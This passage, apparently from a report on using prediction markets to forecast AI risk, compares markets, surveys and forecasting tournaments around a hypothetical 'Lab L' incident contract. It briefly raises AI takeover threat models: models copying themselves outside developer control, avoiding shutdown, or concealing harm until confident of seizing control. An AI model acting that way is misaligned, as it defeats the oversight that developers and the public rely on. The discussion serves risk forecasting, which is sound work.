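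The market also prevents people with an interest in the answer from deciding who gets paid. Anthropic judges jailbreaks at its sole discretion, which may work well while it wants to find them. If Lab L judged reports of its own negligence, it could reject one by calling the evidence incomplete. The resolution source for the Lab L contract only has to decide whether the event happened, not whose information was most valuable. People can still dispute its decision, particularly over what counts as "serious".

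A sponsor that follows many AI companies could combine markets with bounties by running a contract on each company and offering $10,000 for proof about any whose price reaches 20%. Someone who already had proof could risk $1,719 to raise the price from 5% to 20% and trigger the offer. Someone with an invented report would have to risk the same amount with little chance of collecting the bounty, so the sponsor would have far fewer worthless reports to read.

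## Surveys and forecasting tournaments compared with markets

A sponsor who wants a probability for the Lab L contract could ask people for their estimates instead of running a market. In experiments, asking has been about as accurate as trading when researchers combined the answers well. But nearly all of those experiments used questions that people could research from public sources, so they are weaker evidence about cases where an employee has secret information.

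### What each method rewards

An unpaid survey doesn't reward people for good answers, so its results depend on who chooses to reply. Only 17% of the people contacted for a 2022 survey of AI researchers responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. When people lose nothing by being wrong, their answers can also change with the wording of the question. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction, and the median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million after the institute changed the answer format and the examples in the question.

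A flat fee gets more people to answer, but it pays the same for any answer. Suppose the sponsor offers $250 for an estimate of the chance that the regulator will confirm a serious incident at L. A researcher who first spends $20,000 on tests gets $250, and so does someone who guesses in ten seconds. The employee who has read the incident report gets $250 whether they write 40% or, like everyone else, 5%. The fee gives the employee no reason to lie, but it pays nothing extra for the truth, so even a slight fear that L will trace the answer could keep the employee quiet.

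A forecasting tournament ranks or pays people by their accuracy, usually with a proper scoring rule. The most common is the Brier score, which adds up squared errors. On the version that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. An employee who believes an event has a 40% chance but reports 5% worsens their expected score by 0.245, so the rule rewards honest reporting. It also rewards research that makes forecasts more accurate.

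However, tournaments usually average scores over many questions. In a season of 136 questions, reporting the secret honestly would improve the employee's average by less than 0.002 and hardly change their rank. A trader can put their whole budget on the one question they know about, so a market is much better suited to a person with a single important secret. Prizes for the top few places can also undo the scoring rule's reward for honesty, because someone who wins a prize only by placing near the top may do better with an extreme guess.

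Tournaments reward some useful behaviour that markets don't. A second employee who has read the same report earns nothing from a market where the price is already 40%, but a tournament scores both employees, and the sponsor can see that they agree. Some tournaments also rank teams, which gives forecasters a reason to share what they know with teammates, whereas a trader who shares a secret before trading gives away the profit.

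### Trading against asking

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting competition for the US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) describes two seasons in which the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a play-money market or to give scored forecasts, alone or in teams. The questions covered 261 events. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the researchers left out the project's best forecasters, who worked separately.

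Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the forecasts, but the teams beat the market once the researchers combined the forecasts with a statistical formula. Their advantage was largest at the start of long questions, when a warning about L would be most useful. The forum post *Research summary prediction polling* points out that the comparison wasn't entirely even, because the traders didn't work in teams and had no real money at stake.

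The formula drops old forecasts, gives more weight to people with a good record, and then pushes the average away from 50%. This last step, called extremising, helps because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. If the average is p, the new forecast is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where a is a number above 1 that the researchers estimate from earlier seasons. With a at 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

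Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, compared the two methods using the same people. They studied 535 of the project's traders and 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. Before placing any order, traders had to state how probable they thought the event was. Those who did this for at least 25 events received a $250 gift card, regardless of their accuracy. The researchers then scored both the market prices and the stated probabilities for accuracy.

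| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on people with a good record | 0.217 |
| The same, extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the extremised beliefs | 0.210 |

The market easily beats a plain average of people's stated beliefs, but not an average that accounts for timing and skill. That average does better than the market, though the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that much of a market's accuracy comes from how it combines opinions. New trades replace old prices, and people who have traded well have more money to trade with. A sponsor can do much the same in a spreadsheet, using a record of past forecasts.

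The average of the market price and the traders' reported beliefs was also significantly more accurate than the price alone, and it did better on 85% of the questions, so the traders knew things that their trades had not fully conveyed. The reported beliefs were more accurate than the price when a question was still months from closing or when few people were willing to trade at similar prices. Both conditions would apply to the Lab L contract for most of the time it was open.

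The sponsor might still not get the same answers without the market, because the participants saw the market price before they stated a belief and could learn from it. Dana and colleagues also note that their volunteers were well educated and motivated, and had no reason to misreport, but L's staff would have one.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* reports a later comparison that used Hanson's automated trader, which had already been shown to be more accurate than ordinary offer matching. On 136 questions, forecasting teams scored slightly better than traders, but the difference was not statistically significant. Who took part mattered much more. The project called people who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season "superforecasters". Groups of 122 and 139 superforecasters had Brier scores about 21% lower (better) than groups of other participants more than three times as large. Even a plain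 average of the superforecasters' answers was more accurate than the full formula applied to everyone else's.

Superforecasters who qualified by trading went on to forecast as accurately as those who qualified through scored forecasts. A sponsor could therefore use either system for a year to find good forecasters, then pay them for their opinions.

Real-money markets may not predict better than skilled forecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with Polymarket's prices on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Its *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports an average score of 0.135 for the superforecasters and 0.159 for Polymarket over 1,756 daily forecasts, where lower scores are better. The company has an interest in this result. Many of the forecasts also concern the same meetings, so they provide less evidence than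 the same number of independent forecasts would.

### Betting on whether research holds up

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, also compared a survey with a market, on questions closer to the participants' own expertise. They asked psychologists to estimate the chance that each of 44 published findings would replicate, meaning that repeating the experiment would give the same result. They then gave the psychologists $100 each to trade on the same questions. Of the 41 replications finished in time, the market predicted 71% correctly. The average survey answer predicted 58% correctly, which is not significantly better than chance.

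That gap shrank when Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled this project with three others, for a total of 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be chance. The markets had a significantly smaller average error, 0.384 compared with 0.423 for the plain survey average. But when the researchers instead used the share of respondents who thought a finding would probably replicate, the survey's error fell to 0.39.

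In the most recent test, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), the market and the survey each predicted 18 of 28 results correctly. The market's average error was again a little smaller, but the researchers doubt that this is worth the extra cost. The survey came before the market in these studies, and the researchers can't rule out that this made the survey forecasts better than those from a survey with no market to follow.

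Public evidence was enough to make a decent forecast in these studies. In the pooled data, findings with strong original statistical evidence replicated about 74% of the time and the rest 28%, so anyone could have used the strength of that evidence as a rule of thumb. The organisers also kept insiders out. Dreber and colleagues barred people from betting on replications they were carrying out, and Chandrashekar and colleagues excluded the whole replication team. These studies are good tests of how to combine expert opinion, but a sponsor can't learn from them which method would get L's employee to reveal the incident report.

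### One informed person among twenty

The formula that works well on geopolitical questions could hide a warning from inside L. Suppose the sponsor surveys 20 of L's staff. Nineteen have heard nothing and answer 5%, while one has read the incident report and answers 40%. The plain average is 6.75%. Extremising with a at 2 lowers it to 0.5%, far below even the 5% from staff who had heard nothing.

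This happens because extremising assumes that the evidence is spread among many people, but here one employee has nearly all of it. Giving more weight to people with a good record helps only if this employee has one. In the subsidised market, the same employee could raise the price to 14% with $1,000, without persuading anyone. The cost also discourages people who are merely anxious or want attention, whereas a survey counts their answers in full.

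But a sponsor who reads all 20 survey answers, instead of reducing them to one number, will notice the 40% and can ask about it. If the purpose is to find warnings, the unusual answers may be more useful than the average.

### The tournament on human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of global disasters. Participants worked alone and then in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Since nobody can collect a prize after human extinction, the organisers scored long-range answers by how well participants predicted the answers of other skilled forecasters.

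The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He guessed that about half the disagreement came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become this century.

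Each group has plausible reasons to doubt the other. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within months, and many of them suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. The experts knew more about AI, but 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks.

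In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Across all subjects, the two groups had been about equally accurate, and the people most afraid of AI had been about as accurate as the rest. But both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but other things would also have to go wrong for AI to cause extinction.

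### What reasons add to a number

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31.

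The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why their estimates changed. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. The groups were closer on other questions. Both thought that AI more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work would probably arrive by 2100. The worried group put the chance of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

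Much of the disagreement between the worried participants and the sceptics was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

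A market price would have hidden this disagreement. In the model where the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth, two equally rich groups that believe 20% and 0.12% produce a price of about 10 cents, and so does a market in which everyone believes 10%. A policymaker would want to distinguish these cases, because in the first at least one group is badly wrong and it is worth finding out which.

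The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who wanted to see real demonstrations, while its absence would reassure the worried group. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

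Questions like this would make good event contracts because they will be answered within a few years and people on both sides have said in advance what the answer would mean to them. A sponsor could therefore use a small group of forecasters to choose the questions and a market to keep the probabilities up to date.

Written reasons would be especially useful in the case of L. If an employee explains an estimate of 40% by writing that the monitoring system was off for six hours in March, the sponsor knows what to investigate. But that much detail would also make the employee easier to identify than a number or a trade would. A scoring rule rewards only the probability, so somebody still has to check whether the explanation is true.

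The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which it repeatedly asks the same computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry for forecasts and reasons. Their answers can show whether they have changed their minds, whereas a market price can move simply because different people have started trading.

### AI forecasters

By the middle of 2026, AI systems could do much of this work. Most of them are ordinary AI models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports one company founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

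The blog's author asked the system built by FutureSearch, Schwarz's company, whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The similarity of these forecasts doesn't show that they are accurate, but AI systems have also done well on questions with known answers. In the spring season of the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions on subjects such as elections and wars, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July that AI would match the best professional forecasters in about six months.

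AI models have also improved quickly at predicting whether research findings will replicate. In the first round of the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which the Center for Open Science launched in 2025, no AI model beat the score a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. In the second round, nearly all of them did.

It is less clear whether people still improve a market that machines dominate. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran replication markets in 2023 with 97 researchers and a set of simple trading programs, which were much less capable than today's AI models (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). Adding the programs made the researchers' prices more accurate in sociology, much less accurate in psychology and about the same in economics. Each field had only five findings, so these differences may be luck.

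Cheap AI forecasts change what the sponsor of the Lab L contract should pay for. A new forecast every week of 2027 would cost about $416. Suppose the first one puts the chance of a confirmed incident at 10%. If the sponsor still opens the market at 5 cents, the first AI trader can expect to earn $207 for correcting the price with public information. If the sponsor opens at 10 cents, it saves that $207, and its largest possible loss falls from $29,957 to $23,026. An employee who then raises the price to 40 cents can still expect to make $3,112.

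An AI forecast would also make the market price easier to interpret. If systems that have read every public document about L put the probability at 10% and the contract trades at 40 cents, somebody probably has private information, or thinks they do. L's managers could draw the same conclusion and start looking for the trader.

Human forecasters would find it harder to earn money. The forecaster who noticed that L had withdrawn a feature and was hiring incident investigators would be competing with programs that can check for such signs every day. Traders would then be paid mainly for private information, since no AI forecaster can read L's internal logs unless someone gives it access. Employees have most of that information but are not allowed to trade on it. The independent researcher is allowed to trade on the results of new tests of L's public product, which are private until the researcher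 publishes them. A public market on L would therefore be most useful as a way to pay for such tests.

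## Rare and distant outcomes

The Lab L contract covers an event with a probability of several per cent and settles at the end of 2027. Many of the AI risks that people most want to understand are much less likely or further off, and if the worst of them happened, nobody would be alive to collect a payout.

### When the chance is tiny

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system causes $1 trillion of damage in 2027. Its price is a tenth of a cent, which implies a 0.1% chance, but a researcher discovers that the chance is really 0.3%. Under Hanson's rule with b at $10,000, the researcher's best trade risks $20 to gain $10,986, for an expected profit of $13. Trading on equally good evidence that a 10% risk is really 30% would have an expected profit of $1,537.

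The discovery is worth far more than $13 to everyone else, because it raises the estimate of expected damage by $2 billion. But the payment depends only on the probabilities, not on how bad the event would be. A researcher who discovers that the risk is lower than the market price implies earns even less. If the price is 0.3 cents and the researcher learns that the right probability is 0.1%, the best trade risks $10,986 for an expected profit of $9.

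On some exchanges the researcher couldn't make either trade. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes Kalshi's prices as whole cents from 1 to 99, so the lowest price is ten times the fair price for a 0.1% risk.

Cheap contracts also tend to cost more than they are worth. Bürgi and colleagues analysed 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025, covering both sides of about 46,000 contracts. People who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias. It appeared in both busy and quiet markets, though it may have weakened in 2025. Long waits for payment can't explain it, because all the prices came from the last ten days of trading. In the researchers' model, modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances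 are enough to produce it.

Betting against longshots is less profitable than the losses of longshot buyers suggest. If a 5-cent contract wins only 3% of the time, its buyers lose an average of 40% of their money before fees. But someone who bets against it pays 95 cents for a position worth 97, a return of about 2%, which is excellent if the contract settles in a week but poor if it takes a year.

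Checking whether traders make the same mistake about AI disasters would take a very long time. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Testing this at 0.1% would require thousands of comparable events. Out of 3,000, about three should happen if the chance is 0.1% and nine if it is 0.3%. If a checker rejected the 0.1% figure after seeing seven or more, they would wrongly reject a correct forecast about 3% of the time and fail to detect a true chance of 0.3% about 21% of the time. With one contract a year on each of 20 AI companies, collecting 3,000 results would take 150 years. Including other rare events, such as storms, would be quicker, but people who are good at forecasting storms may be bad at forecasting AI. Forecasts from surveys and tournaments are hard to check for the same reasons.

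### The cost of waiting

Traders usually pay for event contracts in full at the start, and on many markets the money earns nothing until the contract settles. At 4% interest, $1 in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. Suppose a contract pays if something impossible happens within ten years. Anyone who buys "no" is certain to win, but if "no" costs more than 68 cents, a safe bond earns more. The "yes" price can therefore stay as high as 32 cents without anyone having a reason to correct it. Traders can sell early, but the next buyer will also want interest for the remaining years.

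The same thing happens with possible events. If the true chance is 10%, buying "yes" beats the bond only when "yes" costs less than 6.8 cents, and buying "no" beats it only when "yes" costs more than 39 cents. At any price in between, someone who knows the true chance does better by buying the bond and keeping quiet. Even for the Lab L contract, which has about a year to run, interest could keep the price at almost 4 cents if the event were impossible.

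Polymarket listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, "no" cost about 96 cents for a $1 payout, according to Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people staked $3.3 million on the question. Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, argues that traders require a higher return when they want cash for other bets. In June 2024, traders gave the Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky, when Neyman thought 1% was about right. Traders who didn't bet against the Democrats at that price passed up a fairly safe return of 16% a year.

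Gebele and Matthes estimated the required return more generally. They looked for Polymarket contracts that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and did not later reverse, and measured how far below $1 the most expensive ones traded. The average required return was 3.1% to 6.9% a year, depending on the method. Near-certain contracts tended to be cheaper when they had longer to run, and correcting for the required return removed 48% to 88% of this effect. Some traders may still have doubted the outcomes, which would make these estimates too high. If traders required 6.9% a year on a ten-year contract, the price of an impossible event could reach 49 cents.

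Platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest on positions. Kalshi pays eligible US customers 3.5% a year on cash and open positions if their average balance is at least $250. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced the scheme in October 2024. Interactive Brokers offers 3.13% on contracts from the exchange ForecastEx.

Polymarket's scheme is narrower, paying a 4% reward from its own treasury only in markets it selects. A published list of these markets covered elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but nothing about AI. The exchange's later documentation still limits the reward to eligible markets.

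The table gives the highest price at which an impossible event can stand before buying "no" beats a bond that pays 4%.

| Time to resolution | No interest on positions | 3.5% interest on positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 5 years | 17.8 cents | 2.5 cents |
| 10 years | 32.4 cents | 4.9 cents |

Interest is clearly worth paying, but 4.9 cents is still far too high for a risk of 0.1%. Interest would also benefit the colleague who watched L fix its problem, because the deposit would earn about as much as in a savings account, plus the expected trading profit.

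The best test so far is in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026), which reports 400 simulated markets where AI traders bet on events with a true chance of 5% or 95%. Some markets settled after four days and others after two years, and traders had the same information in both. Without interest, the longer wait cut the share of wealth that traders held in contracts from 75% to 17%, and raised the average pricing error from 2.0 percentage points to 2.8. Paying interest raised the share to 62% and removed about 83% of the extra error, but the gap between buying and selling offers stayed wider than in the four-day markets.

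That extra error is surprisingly small, given that Maresca's extension of an earlier theoretical model predicted about 6 points. A 2013 study by Page and Clemen, which Maresca summarises, covered 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade and found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points when contracts had more than 100 days left. Real markets also have less information about distant events, which could explain some of the difference. But AI traders may be more willing than people to correct a price for a small gain.

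Paying interest only partly solves the problem. Platforms pay it on a position's current value, so someone who buys contracts for $500 that fall to $250 earns interest on only $250. Kalshi can also change its rate at any time, so someone making a ten-year trade can't count on today's rate. Polymarket rewards holdings in only some markets, which Gebele and Matthes say could make its other markets worse. A trader can collect 4% with no risk on the outcome by holding both "yes" and "no" in a rewarded market, so money may leave unrewarded markets such as those on AI. They don't yet see clear evidence of this in the data.

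### Betting on extinction

Someone who buys "yes" on human extinction can never collect, so a person who puts the chance at 90% has no more financial reason to buy than one who puts it at zero. A commenter on the forum list *AI Doom Markets* describes many such markets as polls weighted by how much play money each trader has. The price can also stay above zero because betting against extinction ties up money until the market resolves, so a price of 3% could come from traders who all think extinction is impossible.

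The pessimist can get something out of a bet if the optimist pays first. Suppose the optimist hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays $200 in ten years if the world survives. At 4% interest, $200 in ten years is worth $135 today. If d is the chance of doom, the bet breaks even when

(1 − d) × $135 = $100,

which gives d = 26%. Someone who believes the chance is higher should take the money, and someone who believes it is lower should offer it.

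In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 up front in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still alive on Earth. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes a similar bet in which Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 plus inflation on the same date. At ordinary interest rates, Colbourn's bet breaks even if the chance of doom is somewhere between 40% and 50%.

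These bets are also loans, and their terms can matter more than beliefs about AI. Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, says he sees the first bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. In the ten-year example, the pessimist in effect borrows at 7.2% a year. Anyone who can otherwise borrow only at a higher rate would benefit from taking the bet, even if they think AI is harmless.

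The optimist, as the lender, also risks not being repaid. If there is a 20% chance that the pessimist won't pay after the world survives, the optimist breaks even at a 7.5% chance of doom instead of 26%. The pessimist could put $135 into bonds as security, but would then have $35 less to spend than before the bet. An ordinary exchange can't run this kind of bet for the same reason, since it makes both sides deposit their largest possible loss.

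Some people bet for other reasons. In 2024 Colbourn made a similar bet for €10,000, which went to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. He said his main aim was to show that he was serious. He also hoped the money would help prevent a disaster, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. His acceptance of the bet is good evidence that he is worried, but not of how likely he thinks a disaster is.

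The reversed bet also does little to pay people for information. An employee who learned that L's next model was likely to kill everyone could take out loans and spend the money, but would gain nothing by telling the lenders why.

### What interest rates can show

If many people expected AI to wipe out humanity, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) shows that rates should also rise if people expect AI to make them much richer, because they would want to spend some of that future wealth now. In the original version of the argument, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either such powerful AI was a long way off or investors expected it to arrive much later than it would.

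People who correctly predict extinction can gain from trading bonds before it happens, which an extinction contract doesn't allow. Bond markets are also large enough to attract investors who research the question. Low long-term interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform or end the world soon.

High interest rates would be harder to interpret, because they could reflect hope, fear or a race for wealth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models people who expect their share of AI labour to depend on how rich they are when it arrives. In this model, that expectation can push interest rates to between 10% and 16%, even if nobody fears extinction.

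The link between growth and interest rates is also open to question. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that different kinds of economic growth can affect rates differently. For example, if people expected AI to bring treatments that add decades of healthy life, they might save for those treatments instead of borrowing.

Interest rates also aren't specific to one company. If an employee traded bonds on evidence about L, the profit would depend partly on inflation, government borrowing and everything else that moves the bond market.

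### Ladders of smaller harms

A ladder is a set of contracts on harms of increasing size. One might pay if an AI disaster kills at least 100 people, another if it kills at least 1,000, and so on. People can collect on the contracts for smaller disasters, which may happen often enough to show whether traders predict them well. The pattern of prices might help people estimate the chance of disasters too large to bet on.

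Manifold has a series like this on AI disasters before 2029. At one point traders put the chance of at least 10,000 deaths at 56% and the chance of at least 1,000 at 55%. The first can't be more likely than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each question had fewer than 15 traders. In a real-money market with the same prices, someone could buy "yes" on 1,000 deaths for 55 cents and "no" on 10,000 for 44. The pair costs 99 cents and always pays at least $1. But a profit of one cent after several years is less than a savings account would earn, so traders might leave even an obvious contradiction in place.

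Even coherent prices would leave a lot of guesswork. Suppose the chance of at least 1,000 deaths is 10%, and each tenfold increase in the death toll halves the chance. If that pattern holds up to 8 billion deaths, the chance of that outcome is about 0.08%. If each tenfold increase instead cuts the chance by 30%, the result is about 0.85%, roughly ten times as high. Prices from a few thinly traded contracts aren't enough to tell which pattern is right.

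Forecasts of smaller disasters may also reveal little about the risk of much larger ones. A faulty medical system could kill 100 people or 1,000 for much the same reasons, but an AI system that tried to take control of the world might cause no deaths until it was confident of winning. Macey and Enriques argue that exchanges should refuse contracts that give people strong incentives to cause harm, which is an objection to listing contracts on smaller disasters at all.

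Contracts on separate ranges of harm, one of which must come true, would tie up less money. A trader who holds "no" on two ranges is sure to win at least one of those bets, so Polymarket lets traders in such markets exchange the pair for $1 in cash and "yes" contracts on the remaining ranges. Gebele and Matthes find that this makes prices more accurate. Under their formula, if there are eight ranges and seven are impossible, the ten-year ceiling on the price of each of the seven falls from 32 cents to 4.6 cents. But the seven prices can still add up to 32 cents, so someone who wants to know the chance of any disaster at all is no better off.

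### Precursors

A precursor is an earlier event that makes the catastrophe more likely. Suppose a contract pays if an official tester finds by the end of 2028 that an AI model has copied itself outside its developer's control. Forecasters think that the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 is 2% if the tester finds this, and 0.2% otherwise. The overall chance is then

2% × price + 0.2% × (1 − price),

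where the price is read as the probability of the finding. A price of 10 cents gives 0.38%, and a price of 40 cents gives 0.92%.

A trader can earn much more from the same knowledge by betting on the precursor. With b at $10,000, someone who correctly raises the precursor's price from 10 cents to 40 can expect to make $3,112. Correctly raising the price of a contract on the catastrophe itself from 0.38 cents to 0.92 would earn an expected $27, and the trader would have to survive until 2040 to collect it.

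However, the market supplies only one of the three numbers in the formula. The 2% and the 0.2% must come from another source, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes. If they were equal, the price of the precursor would not help anyone estimate the probability of the catastrophe. Good precursors are also hard to find, as the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical forecasters discovered.

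The two estimates also have to stay the same when the price moves. If the price rises to 40 cents because L's model has become better at escaping, the 0.92% may be about right. But if it rises because the tester has started to count harmless copies made during routine maintenance, a positive finding is less alarming and 2% is too high. The precursor also has to come early enough for anyone to notice it. If the most likely route to catastrophe doesn't include the precursor, the price can be low even when the risk of catastrophe is high.

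Finally, the price can be misleading if the precursor affects how likely traders are to survive. Suppose a pessimist expects to survive with 90% probability if governments agree to a moratorium on advanced AI, and with 50% probability if they don't. The pessimist gives the moratorium a 10% chance and cares about money only in worlds where they survive. They should pay up to 16.7 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium happens, and if enough traders think this way, the price will be too high.

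The Lab L contract covers a modest kind of precursor. A confirmed incident at one company would be a reason to worry more about AI, but most incidents that a regulator calls serious would still be far less severe than a catastrophe.

### Settling early and paying more

A sponsor can also pay traders before anyone knows the answer. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for forecasts that reach to 2050. It would reward forecasters as facts came in. Where facts were missing, it would use other signals, such as indirect indicators, comparisons with other people's forecasts and later market prices. The system would label these signals as provisional and keep them separate from confirmed facts.

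Settling bets at a later market price works best if people will learn something important before then. If L's safety tests become public next year, a trader who predicts the results correctly today can profit when the price moves. But if no new evidence arrives, traders are only predicting one another's opinions. Yudkowsky set up a Manifold question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. It was due to be cancelled around the start of 2027, so traders could profit only by selling at a better price before then. It once stood at 13%, while a similar question without this feature stood at 5%. The difference may be because different people traded on the two questions. Events before 2027 are unlikely to show which number was closer.

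Early settlement doesn't remove the cost of waiting. Suppose a question resolves in ten years, but a contract on it pays out next year at that year's market price. Next year's traders will still want interest for the remaining nine years, so today's price reflects interest for all ten.

Empiricrafting accepts that traders in longer contracts need at least the return on a safe investment. The platform can provide most of that return cheaply by keeping deposits in government bonds and passing on the interest. Making small probabilities worth researching costs much more. To offer an expected $20,000 to the person who could raise the estimated chance of catastrophe from 0.38% to 0.92%, the sponsor would have to set b at $7.3 million and hold a reserve of about $41 million. A contract on the precursor could offer that person the same expected reward with b at about $64,000 and a reserve of $148,000.

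## Traders who can move the price or cause the outcome

The precursor contract needs a reserve of $148,000, and a trader could win nearly all of it by making the precursor happen. That would be outcome manipulation, which means changing an event or its resolution to profit from a position, and it could make a market on AI risk dangerous. Price manipulation means trading to make the price misleading, which makes the market less useful. People who do it usually expect to lose money on the trades and gain elsewhere, for instance by reassuring investors.

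### How a manipulator can improve the price

Someone who trades to mislead has to buy contracts for more than they are worth or sell them for less, so better-informed traders profit at that person's expense. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea modelled this in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). In their model, traders decide how much to spend on information, and one trader also wants the price to be close to a private target. The others know only the target's average value, and they allow for it, so the average has no effect on the price. They can't allow for how far the actual target is from that average. The trading this difference causes makes information more profitable, as casual betting does on Polymarket, so people collect more of it, and the price can end up more accurate than without the manipulator.

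Early experiments mostly supported this. In a laboratory market run by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter in 2006, some participants earned a bonus for raising the price. The others changed the prices at which they would trade, and the market was no less accurate. Macey and Enriques conclude from such experiments, and from the history of election betting, that people who try to manipulate prices usually move them only briefly and lose money. In the 1990s, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

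The largest field experiment found much more lasting effects. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*) randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to have their price raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5 or left alone. The markets had an average of 27 traders each.

| Time after the trade | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
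|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Markets with more traders recovered faster. In the first week, markets with an above-average number of traders reversed 33% of the change, while the others reversed 17%. Markets on questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi think an outside forecast helps because traders who have one rely less on the price to form their opinion.

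These markets used mana, and the researchers chose only those where they could move the price for 200 mana, or about $2. They then repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. Moving the price by 4 points cost $15.72 on average, and the results were broadly similar over six days.

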